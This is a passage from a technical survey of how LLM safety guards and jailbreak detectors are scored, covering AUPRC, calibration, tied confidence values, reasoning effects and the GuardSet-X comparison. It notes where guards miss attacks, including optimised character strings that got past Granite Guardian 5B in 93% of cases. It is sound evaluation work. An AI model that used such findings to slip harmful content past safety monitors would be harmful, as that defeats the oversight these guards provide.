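| Perspective | 0.787 | 0.532 |

ToxicChat consists of real messages to a chatbot, and only 362 of the 2,853 in a later version of its test set are toxic. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.13 on that set, compared with 0.48 on Meta's own test. So the drop in Llama Guard's AUPRC from 0.945 on Meta's test to 0.626 on ToxicChat doesn't by itself show that its ranking got worse.

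### One score from many categories

Like the MoJE team after them, Inan and colleagues used the highest of OpenAI's category probabilities as the score for a prompt:

$$\hat{y}_i = \max_{c} \hat{y}_{c,i}$$

A prompt with 0.02 for hate, 0.35 for violence and 0.03 for self-harm gets a score of 0.35. Taking the highest category score is simple and works for any number of categories, but it affects the fairness of the comparison in several ways.

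This scoring method can credit a guard for flagging a prompt for the wrong reason. If a service gives a question about tax fraud a high score for "violence", the question still counts as a correct detection. The team chose this method deliberately because different vendors' categories don't match.

A bigger problem is that the rule can't make up for a missing category. In Meta's collection, 69% of the unsafe prompts concern criminal planning, illegal drugs or weapons, and OpenAI's service had no category for any of these. It caught 5.7% of the weapons prompts and 0.8% of the drug prompts. These low rates mostly reflect what OpenAI built the service to detect, much like the zeros of Azure's jailbreak endpoint on plain harmful questions.

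More categories also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each of 11 categories flagged 1% of safe prompts independently, taking the highest score would flag 10.5% of them. In practice the categories overlap, so the increase is probably smaller. But a single category with high scores on harmless text can still push safe prompts up the combined ranking.

Llama Guard avoids some of these problems because its categories are part of its input and can be changed, unlike those of a fixed service. On OpenAI's dataset, it had an AUPRC of 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's categories plus descriptions and a few examples. Only the last result beats OpenAI's own score of 0.856.

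For results within one category, Inan and colleagues gave the services an easier test than they gave Llama Guard. When they scored Llama Guard on violence, for example, they kept unsafe prompts from other categories as negatives, but they removed those prompts when they scored the services. They acknowledge that removing them can make results look too good, since those prompts are often the hardest to tell apart from the positives.

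### What a ranking metric adds to F1

Later evaluations used the same scoring method and show why it is useful. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned two versions of Llama Guard on NVIDIA's safety data, which include a "Needs Caution" category for ambiguous cases. One version learned to treat these cases as unsafe, and the other as safe. *AEGIS* also tested NeMo43B, a general-purpose NVIDIA model.

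| Guard, on NVIDIA's test set | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.930 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned, ambiguous cases as unsafe | 0.941 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned, ambiguous cases as safe | 0.941 | 0.76 |
| NeMo43B | – | 0.83 |
| NeMo43B, fine-tuned | – | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning raised F1 greatly but barely changed the AUPRC, which suggests that the original model already ranked these prompts well and that fine-tuning mostly changed how many of them it flagged. The two fine-tuned versions have the same AUPRC but differ by nine points in F1.

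NeMo43B has no AUPRC because the team couldn't access its log-probabilities, even though it was their own company's model. Its F1 of 0.83 is higher than the original Llama Guard's 0.62, but without an AUPRC we can't tell whether it ranks prompts better or just has a more suitable threshold.

Fine-tuning did improve the ranking for TWGuard. Chu and colleagues at Chunghwa Telecom fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts because it missed local slang and indirect insults. They tested the original and fine-tuned models on 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts.

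| Metric | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.843 | 0.992 |
| Recall | 0.564 | 0.940 |
| FPR | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| F1 | 0.676 | 0.965 |
| AUPRC | 0.654 | 0.970 |

The AUPRC in the last row shows that Llama Guard 3 could not have matched TWGuard at any threshold. TWGuard caught 125 unsafe prompts with one false alarm. Any ranking that allows such an operating point has an AUPRC of about 0.9 or more, whereas Llama Guard 3's is 0.654.

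The same team trained two further versions on balanced data, one with and one without extra machine-written unsafe prompts. The extra data lowered the FPR from 1.7% to 0.9%, but recall fell from 0.977 to 0.962 and AUPRC hardly changed (0.952 and 0.950). Chu and colleagues conclude that the extra data didn't substantially change the overall ranking. The version trained with it had four fewer false alarms and two more misses, a difference that a small change of threshold might also have produced.

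### Overconfidence and ranking

A guard that gives a prompt 0.95 may be wrong far more often than one time in 20, even though a score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability. In October 2024, Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guards on 12 benchmarks, using normalised first-token probabilities as scores. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by the guard's confidence in its own label, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a guard's average confidence in a bin is 95% and it is right on 70% of those predictions, the gap is 25 percentage points.

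For guards that screen prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. Most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. ECE was higher on a set of adversarial jailbreak prompts, at 69.3% for the first Llama Guard and 34.9% for WildGuard, even though WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on that set.

A guard can be poorly calibrated and still rank prompts well. Suppose it gives three jailbreaks the scores 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and three benign prompts 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94. Its AUROC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5 it flags all six prompts, with an average confidence of 96.5% and an accuracy of 50%, so its ECE is 46.5%. Conversely, on a test with 10% jailbreaks, a guard that gives every prompt a score of 0.10 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

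Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that need no retraining, and none of them changes AUROC on a given dataset. Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same positive number, which moves the scores toward or away from 0.5 without changing their order or the labels. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label on an empty prompt. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank space a 98.9% probability of "safe", so the correction amounts to lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.011. The third method makes a similar shift, based on the average prediction for a batch of prompts.

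None of these methods fixed the miscalibration. For the first Llama Guard, the average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3% with temperature scaling and to 25.8% with contextual calibration. For WildGuard, contextual calibration raised the average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%.

Miscalibration harms the ranking when it affects some prompts more than others. The first Llama Guard gave a blank space a 75.5% probability of "safe", but gave a prompt consisting of the single word "unsafe" only 18.2%. A harmless prompt that gets a high score because of one such word can rank above a politely phrased jailbreak. Rescaling the scores with an increasing function can't fix this, because it keeps the two prompts in the same order.

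*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) measures ranking, performance at a fixed threshold and calibration together. Its guard, LLaDA-Guard, computes its score from how well the model can fill in hidden tokens, rather than from a label. It hides 15% of the tokens in a text and measures the log-likelihood of the hidden tokens, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the first log-likelihood minus the second, averaged over three random selections of tokens. The guard flags the text if the score is positive.

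The team compared 13 guards on three sets of prompts and three sets of model responses. The ECE also covers a seventh set, made up of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Guard | AUPRC | F1 at 0.5 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 |
| WildGuard | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.088 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.095 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.773 | 0.353 | 0.198 |

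Qwen3Guard is best at ranking, while LLaDA-Guard has the best F1 and calibration. These metrics can diverge widely. On one response set, ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC of 0.909 but an F1 of 0.262. About half the responses in that set were unsafe, so flagging every response would have given an F1 of about 0.67.

Lek and colleagues argue for the fixed threshold because companies often don't know what share of their traffic is harmful and so can't tune the threshold to it. That is a good reason to prefer LLaDA-Guard for use with its default settings. A company with its own benign traffic can use it to set a threshold, and so has more reason to look at the ranking. LLaDA-Guard also leads WildGuard in F1 by only 0.0008, which is too small to mean much.

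The team also scored LLaDA-Guard in the usual way, by the probability of its label. On the five datasets in this comparison, average AUPRC fell from 0.916 to 0.889, and F1 from 0.860 to 0.792. This shows that one model can produce two different rankings. It is weaker evidence that the new method is better in general, because the team had trained the model to reconstruct texts, not to write labels.

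### When the first token gives no score

First-token scoring works only if the guard's output begins with the label and the two labels start with different tokens. A guard that answers in a structured format such as JSON may start with a bracket whatever its verdict. The bracket's probability then can't serve as a score, so the tester has to read the probabilities at the first token where the labels differ.

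Some vocabularies also split a label into pieces. If "unsafe" is split into "un" and "safe", its probability is the probability of "un" multiplied by the probability of "safe" given "un". If these are 0.30 and 0.98, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.294. The tester should calculate each complete label's probability this way and then normalise.

A guard with three labels can be scored in more than one way. Qwen3Guard can answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". A strict user would add the probabilities of "controversial" and "unsafe", and a lenient one would use "unsafe" alone. These two scores can rank prompts differently, so the same guard can have two AUROCs. Chu and colleagues compared only the labels and found that counting "controversial" as unsafe raised F1 but tripled the FPR. Guards that write out their reasoning before the label are also harder to score, because the label's probability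 then depends on the reasoning generated in that run.

The most common obstacle is a hosted model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. Anyone can read them from an open model such as Llama Guard by running it on their own hardware, but access through commercial services is patchy and changes often:

- **OpenAI's older models.** In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirms a working request for the 20 likeliest tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason before answering. Users in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that reasoning models had returned no log-probabilities since o1-preview.
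- **GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4.** Developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* did get the log-probability of the token the model wrote, including with reasoning switched off. Requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on several of these models. The variant in TWGuard would still work here, because it needs only the written token.
- **GPT-6 Astra.** According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), this model, released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor switching off reasoning.
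- **Claude.** Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the request for log-probabilities among the fields that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores. The interface silently drops most unsupported fields, so a test script may not get an error message.
- **Gemini.** In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, the answer to a user's question was that Gemini didn't yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The answer doesn't cover Gemini's native interface.

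A tester who builds a guard from one of the newest hosted models may therefore get only labels, as Meta did with GPT-4 in 2023. Dedicated classifiers sometimes provide scores. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering moderation scores for both the prompt and the response within an ordinary request to its models. But those scores come from its moderation model, so a tester can't use them to rank prompts by the chat model's own judgement.

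## Apple and OpenAI tests of confidence stated by language models

A tester who can't see a model's token probabilities can still ask the model to state its confidence. In OpenAI's jailbreak check, a general-purpose model reads the conversation and writes a true/false verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. Testers can compute an AUROC from these confidence scores. But language models tend to repeat the same few round numbers, and the resulting ties can leave a guard with no usable threshold at a low false-positive rate.

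### OpenAI's benchmark of its jailbreak check

OpenAI tested the check with four of its models on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. About three quarters of the attacks in the pool it sampled from belong to one collection, Red Queen. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmless conversations by expanding single harmless prompts into five-turn dialogues.

| Model | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 95% recall | Median time |
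|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 7.4 s |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.813 | 0.000 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 7.1 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 3.0 s |
| GPT-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.500 | 1.5 s |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 separate the two groups almost perfectly. The test may have been easy, because model-written dialogues based on harmless prompts probably include fewer borderline cases than real traffic.

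GPT-4.1-mini has a respectable AUROC of 0.928, but neither it nor GPT-5-mini catches any attacks at 1% FPR. With 2,000 harmless conversations, the 1% limit allows 20 false alarms. A recall of zero therefore means that at least 21 harmless conversations had a confidence at least as high as the highest for any attack.

### How ties produce a recall of zero

OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the zeros, but repeated values are a likely cause. Suppose a guard writes only four different values for 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations:

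| Stated confidence | Attacks | Harmless conversations | TPR with the threshold here | FPR with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 15 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.90 | 320 | 15 | 92% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 50 | 270 | 97% | 30% |
| 0 | 30 | 700 | 100% | 100% |

No threshold can separate conversations with the same value, so the guard has to flag all 615 conversations at 0.95 or none. Flagging them gives an FPR of 1.5%, over the 1% limit. Recall at 1% FPR is therefore zero, even though the AUROC is 0.961 and the guard catches 60% of attacks at 1.5% FPR.

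AUROC hides the problem because it counts each tie as half a win, which is equivalent to joining the points on the ROC curve with straight lines. The line from the bottom left corner to the first point passes through a TPR of 40% at 1% FPR. A company could get that result only by flagging a random two thirds of the conversations scored 0.95. The guard's TPR at 1% FPR is therefore 40% with interpolation and 0% without it, so testers should state in published tables which rule they used.

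OpenAI's precision figures also suggest curves with few points. GPT-5-mini has the same precision at 80%, 90% and 95% recall, as it would if one threshold served for all three. GPT-4.1-mini's precision drops from 0.968 at 90% recall to 0.500 at 95%. Flagging everything in a balanced test gives a precision of 0.500, so the guard apparently has no useful threshold that reaches 95% recall.

### Confidence in what?

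Ties can't be the whole explanation, because both small models have a lower AUROC than they would if their confidences were reduced to yes or no at a single threshold. GPT-5-mini's precision of 0.832 at a recall of at least 95% implies an FPR of 19% to 20% at that threshold. If every conversation above the threshold had one value and every conversation below it another, the AUROC would be (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, or at least 0.88, but the published value is 0.813. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives at least 0.935, compared with the published 0.928. Both rankings are worse with the finer confidence values, so harmless conversations must often have had higher confidences than attacks on the same side of the threshold.

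One possible reason is that "confidence" is ambiguous. A model may classify a conversation as harmless by writing "false" with a confidence of 0.95, meaning a 95% probability that the verdict is correct. If the evaluation ranks conversations by confidence alone, this one will rank among the most likely attacks. A tester can avoid the problem by using the confidence *c* as the score when the verdict is "true" and 1 − *c* when it is "false".

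This is also an inference from the published figures. Users can rerun the benchmark with OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, which saves a results file for each model. Counting the distinct confidence values for attacks and for harmless conversations should show whether ties, reversed scores or both produced the zeros.

### Stated probabilities on another task

In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) did count the distinct values, though for a different task, detecting malicious "agent skills", which are instruction files that AI agents load to do a job. Four chat models read each file and wrote a true/false verdict and a probability, much as in OpenAI's check. On 1,947 test files, the probabilities took only 13 to 60 distinct values. The team's own small classifier, also called SkillScreen, returns a continuous score.

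| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | FPR at a threshold of 0.5 | FPR at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.950 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with eight examples | 0.958 | 87.9% | 2.5% | 95.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.862 | 65.9% | 2.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.862 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.707 | 68.1% | 28.0% | 96.6% |
| SkillScreen | 0.992 | 95.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% |

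The chat models would have to flag nearly every benign file to catch 99% of malicious ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' coarse probabilities. SkillScreen had an advantage because it was trained on files from the same sources, but the pattern also appears on sources that were new to it. On those sources, GPT-5.5 with examples had a higher AUROC than SkillScreen (0.941 against 0.916), but its FPR at 99% recall was 79.8%, compared with 50.5% for SkillScreen.

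Coarse values are probably only part of the reason. A detector that confidently misclassifies a few malicious files also needs a high FPR to reach 99% recall, however finely it scores the rest. At a strict threshold, GPT-5.5 caught 72.1% of malicious files with an FPR of 0.7%, so a stated probability can have a usable operating point below 1% FPR.

### Apple's comparison with token probabilities

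*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compares stated confidence with token probabilities on the same model. Its main question is how reasoning affects a classifier that must keep false alarms rare. It covers safety detection, on nine sets of prompts and model responses, and hallucination detection, in which the model checks whether an answer agrees with a source text, on six sets.

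The team tested eight general-purpose models. Five reason only on request: Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion). The other three, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, reason by default. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on safety data that includes written reasoning, and tested two existing hallucination detectors, Lynx 8B and 70B.

Each model classified every text with and without reasoning. In the runs without reasoning, the team ended the prompt with the opening of a JSON answer, so that the next token had to be the label, and used the probability of "Unsafe" as the score. The team also gave reasoning models an empty reasoning block to stop them from reasoning. In the runs with reasoning, the model wrote its reasoning first, and the team then added the same JSON opening.

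These are the averages on the safety data for five of the models, with the result without reasoning first in each pair:

| Model | Accuracy, without → with | AUROC, without → with | Recall at 1% FPR, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 76.9% → 80.6% | 0.884 → 0.855 | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 0.879 → 0.882 | 36.1% → 24.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 0.872 → 0.858 | 31.7% → 8.1% |
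| K2-Think | 81.7% → 82.4% | 0.889 → 0.881 | 39.8% → 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9% → 80.2% | 0.894 → 0.880 | 39.9% → 22.3% |

Reasoning raised accuracy on the safety data for seven of the nine models tested but lowered recall at 1% FPR for all nine. The fine-tuned Llama shows why accuracy can mislead here. With reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At 1% FPR, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning. The gap between its recall with and without reasoning narrows as the allowed FPR rises, and at 5% FPR it caught 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

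For hallucination detection, the trade-off depends more on the FPR limit. QwQ-32B did worse with reasoning than without it at 1% FPR (39.2% against 51.8%), equally well at 3%, and better at 5%.

### Why reasoning lowers recall at a strict limit

Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes scores toward 0 and 1, including for texts that the model gets wrong. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability of "Unsafe" at that point. For one harmless prompt, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily toward 100%.

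Part of that average climb comes from how the team chose the texts. The model ended up misclassifying all of them, so their final probability had to be above 50%. Without reasoning, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and added 63 new false alarms. Fewer safe texts crossed 0.5 with reasoning, but those that did tended to score near the top of the ranking, where a 1% limit puts the threshold.

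Extreme scores do harm only when they change the order of the texts, as can happen when wrong verdicts become as extreme as right ones. Suppose that without reasoning, a safe text scores 0.6 and an unsafe one 0.9, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. If reasoning moves the safe text to 0.999 and the unsafe one to 0.998, any threshold that catches the unsafe text also flags the safe one.

This can produce a recall of zero even when the scores are not round numbers. The fine-tuned Llama's scores were token probabilities, but with reasoning it caught none of the unsafe responses in two of the nine safety sets at 1% FPR. Without reasoning, it caught 21.2% and 78.2% of the unsafe responses in those two sets. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, so its recall of zero could have a similar cause.

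Later tests on dedicated guards show the same weakness. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares GuardReasoner-1B, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, with a 395-million-parameter classifier that returns a probability directly. At 1% FPR, the reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful texts and the classifier caught 44.8%. The two also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

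Na isolated the effect of reasoning on F1 by training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model with and without written reasoning. The average F1 was 81.4 in both cases, so reasoning didn't improve the default decisions here either. Only Apple's classifier gained accuracy from reasoning. The difference may have arisen because Chegini and colleagues turned reasoning on and off when running a model, whereas Na trained a separate version for each mode.

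A second study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), examined GuardReasoner-VL, a version for text and images. The guard wrote about 238 tokens and took 10 seconds per verdict, and 99.8% of its token scores were at 0 or 1. Guards that don't reason can also be confidently wrong. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard had a high rate of errors made with more than 90% confidence, despite its high AUPRC.

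### Stated confidence against token scores

For the comparison with stated confidence, Chegini and colleagues used QwQ-32B and asked it for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100. They then scored the same answers twice, once by the probability of the label token and once by the written number. The average recall at 1% FPR on the nine safety sets was:

| | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
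| Without reasoning | 30.6% | 10.0% |
| With reasoning | 16.8% | 15.5% |

The written number gave a recall of zero on five of the nine sets without reasoning and on four with it, while the token probability never did. Yet the two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Chegini and colleagues suggest that the written numbers are too coarse to adjust the threshold finely, an explanation that also fits OpenAI's table.

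They conclude that token scores are much better when false alarms must be rare. This is clearly true when the models don't use reasoning. When they do, the average difference is only 1.3 points, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine sets. On OpenAI's moderation data, stated confidence caught 29.0% of unsafe prompts, compared with 6.7% for the token score.

When a hosted reasoning model hides its probabilities, the confidence number it writes may be nearly as good as the hidden score. Most of the loss comes from the reasoning, which lowered the token score from 30.6% to 16.8%. But this is an average for one model, and the results differ widely between datasets.

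The wording of the prompt also matters. QwQ-32B's token score with reasoning had a recall of 8.1% when the prompt asked only for a label and 16.8% when it also asked for a confidence. Apple's prompt defined confidence as certainty that the label is correct, so a "Safe" label with a confidence of 95 must be converted to a low risk score, as above. One of the prompt's sample answers is "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15, which seems inconsistent with that definition.

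### Combining the two modes

To fix this, Chegini and colleagues averaged the scores from the two modes with equal weight. A safe text that scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.30 without averages 0.645. An unsafe text that scores 0.99 and 0.80 averages 0.895, so a threshold can separate the two texts again.

The method worked best for hallucinations. On a set of questions about Covid, QwQ-32B's recall at 1% FPR was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% for the average. On the safety data, the average usually came close to the better mode. For Qwen2.5 32B, the average had the highest accuracy, 82.2%, but its recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning.

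The average requires two runs per text and a model whose reasoning the tester can switch off. Chegini and colleagues also tried a less demanding remedy, instructing the model to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Running the models without reasoning still gave better results overall.

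That instruction might also help with models that return only labels. Asking for 60%, 80% and 99% certainty could produce three different sets of labels, and so three operating points. The team didn't test this use, and a model might not follow the percentages consistently.

### Finer numbers

Another approach keeps the written scale but gets more distinct scores from it. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 9, then computes the average grade from the probabilities of all ten digits instead of using the digit the model writes. Suppose the model gives 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% for one prompt, and 30%, 60% and 10% for another. It would most likely write 8 for both, but the averages are 8.2 and 7.8, which breaks the tie.

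SelfGrader then obtains a second grade, for how benign the prompt is, subtracts it from 9 and averages the result with the first grade. The method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with models that don't expose them, but it shows how much information is lost by using only the single written digit.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, instead trained a guard to write better numbers. The guard reasons first, then writes a risk score from 0 to 100. Its training reward fell in proportion to the distance between this score and a target based on a stronger model's rating. The score measures severity, not the chance of being right, so a company can set the threshold at 20 for a strict policy or 60 for a loose one. This works without token access. But the paper's F1 scores for strict, moderate and loose policies don't show whether the risk scores take enough distinct values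 near the top of the scale for a 1% limit.

### Repeated sampling

A tester who has only labels can also run the guard several times on each prompt, with random sampling on, and use the share of runs that flag it as the prompt's score. With *k* runs, the score has *k* + 1 possible values. Five runs give 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. These allow up to five operating points besides flagging everything or nothing, but five runs take five times as much compute as one.

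This only helps if the verdict changes from run to run, and guards' verdicts rarely do. Na sampled GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning five times per input. Two runs disagreed on only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images.

These rates limit how many prompts can get a score between 0 and 1. If a guard flags a certain prompt with probability *q* on each run, then

$$P(\text{two runs disagree}) = 2q(1-q)$$

$$P(\text{five runs are not unanimous}) = 5q(1-q)\,[1-q(1-q)]$$

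The second probability is between 1.9 and 2.5 times the first, whatever *q* is. So a disagreement rate of 2.5% means five runs would split on about 5% to 6% of texts. The rest would still score exactly 0 or 1.

With so many ties at 1, a strict limit on false positives may again leave no usable threshold. If a guard flags the same 10% of benign prompts on nearly every run, requiring all five votes will hardly lower its FPR, and adding more runs won't help either.

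*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows this with a guard for a different kind of attack. The guard is used in online organisations whose members vote on proposals for what their shared software should do. It uses GPT-4o to check whether each proposal's code matches its description. It takes the majority answer over several runs, so its final output is still a label.

| Runs | Recall | F1 | Cost per proposal |
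|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.2% | 0.812 | $0.016 |
| 3 | 97.7% | 0.843 | $0.048 |
| 5 | 97.7% | 0.839 | $0.080 |
| 7 | 97.7% | 0.835 | $0.112 |

Voting over three runs caught two borderline attacks that a single run had missed, and more runs brought no further improvement. The published ratios are consistent with a test set of 44 malicious and 100 benign proposals, with about 16 false alarms for either one run or seven. The runs can happen in parallel, so the wait stays at about nine seconds, but each run adds to the cost.

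Sampling did better outside the field of guards, in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which measured the calibration of models that answer questions about images. Reasoning made token probabilities less well calibrated in most settings, but it improved the calibration of agreement between repeated answers in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that had a baseline. With reasoning, agreement was the best calibrated of three measures in 13 of the 16. But good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking, and questions with many possible answers leave more room for disagreement than a choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

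A tester could also ask for a confidence on every run and average the numbers. Five runs would then allow many more scores than the six possible with five votes. A harmless prompt would still rank near the top if the model were confidently wrong about it every time.

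## GuardSet-X: nineteen guards compared by their labels

When some guards in a comparison can't supply a score, a tester can compare all of them by their labels alone. GuardSet-X, a 2025 benchmark first released as Poly-Guard, did this with 19 guards. Using labels allowed it to include every product, but the results then depended on the threshold each vendor had set and on the share of unsafe prompts in the test.

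### The benchmark and its results

GuardSet-X has more than 100,000 examples from eight domains: social media, finance, law, code, cybersecurity, human resources, education and general regulation. The team collected over 150 written policies, such as Instagram's rules and the EU's AI Act, and used language models to split them into more than 1,000 specific rules. Other models then wrote content that breaks each rule. For much of the data, a model also rewrote each unsafe example as a safe one, changing as few words as possible to keep the sensitive vocabulary but make the purpose harmless. The benign half of the test is therefore unusually hard, so false-positive rates should be higher than on ordinary traffic.

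The guards include five versions of Llama Guard, services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and a GPT-4o-based guard that the paper calls LLM Guard, which is also the name of a ProtectAI product. GuardSet-X ran each guard in its default configuration and reported recall, FPR and F1. It left out AUPRC because services such as Azure and Bedrock don't expose scores, and because nobody has shown that the token probabilities of guards like Llama Guard are calibrated.

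The first reason is only partly true, because Bedrock returns confidence levels and Azure's content filter returns severities, and both put prompts in a rough order. The second reason is weak, because a ranking metric doesn't require calibration.

These are the averages for 12 of the guards on posts based on Instagram's rules, which the team sorted into 23 categories:

| Guard | Recall | FPR | F1 |
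|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard (GPT-4o) | 76.8% | 21.1% | 0.769 |
| WildGuard | 85.5% | 37.9% | 0.763 |
| Aegis Defensive | 73.0% | 19.7% | 0.743 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 85.4% | 52.7% | 0.716 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 63.9% | 22.1% | 0.679 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.0% | 15.7% | 0.605 |
| Aegis Permissive | 50.0% | 7.2% | 0.603 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45.3% | 6.6% | 0.575 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.9% | 44.3% | 0.466 |
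| Amazon Bedrock | 26.6% | 8.0% | 0.377 |
| Llama Guard (first version) | 20.0% | 1.5% | 0.294 |
| Azure content safety | 12.1% | 3.3% | 0.190 |

Half of the examples are unsafe, so a guard that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.667. Only six of the 19 guards did better than that on the Instagram posts.

### What labels can and can't settle

A comparison by labels can include any guard, even one that returns only true or false. It also measures how each guard performs at its default setting, which most customers probably keep. A guard's ability to rank inputs well doesn't help those customers if its default threshold is badly placed.

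Labels can also be enough to show which of two guards has the better default setting. LLM Guard caught more unsafe posts than Granite Guardian 5B and flagged slightly fewer safe ones, so its default is better however misses and false alarms are weighted.

In most pairs in the table, though, one guard catches more and also raises more false alarms, so the two may differ only in where their makers set the threshold. For example, the two Aegis guards, which are the fine-tuned versions of Llama Guard from *AEGIS*, had the same AUPRC on NVIDIA's test set. But on the Instagram posts, Defensive, the version that learned to treat ambiguous cases as unsafe, has an F1 14 points higher than Permissive. Judged by F1 alone, Defensive would seem much better at recognising unsafe content, but the gap may mostly reflect a lower threshold for flagging.

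The same doubt applies to progress within the Llama Guard series. GuardSet-X notes that average F1 on the Instagram posts rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. But from Llama Guard 3 8B to Llama Guard 4, recall rose by 5.7 points and FPR by 9.1. Lowering the older model's threshold might have had a similar effect. Comparing the two models at the same FPR would test this, and GuardSet-X could have done so because both are open.

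Thresholds may also affect the robustness results. The team took unsafe examples that five leading guards had all caught and added strings of characters optimised to evade detection. On average, 93% of the altered examples got past Granite Guardian 5B, but only 20% got past WildGuard. WildGuard also had the highest FPR of the five on the Instagram posts. A guard that flags readily may give these examples scores far above its threshold, so an attack would have to lower them further to succeed. WildGuard may also be harder to fool, but we can't tell these explanations apart from the labels alone.

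The team also found that guards tend to avoid false alarms but miss more unsafe content as a result. On social media, average precision was 0.701 and average recall 0.479. Liu and colleagues found the same tendency by comparing error rates on older public datasets, and they attribute it to overconfidence in the "safe" label. On ToxicChat, for example, Llama Guard 3 missed 50% of the harmful prompts and flagged 5% of the others. The same guard showed the opposite tendency on model responses from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and the answers to them, where it flagged 35.3% of the safe responses and missed 3.7% of the unsafe ones.

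A comparison based only on recall is even more sensitive to the threshold, because a guard that flags everything gets 100%. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples and treats recall as the critical metric, because it considers missing harmful content riskier than a false alarm. Qwen's guard ranked first, with 83.97% recall.

### How F1 changes with prevalence

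F1 penalises false alarms but leaves out true negatives. In the invented test from the first section, the guard's F1 of 0.711 would stay the same if its 45 false alarms came from 9,000 benign prompts instead of 900, although its FPR would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

F1 also depends on the prevalence π, as the formula shows when written in terms of rates:

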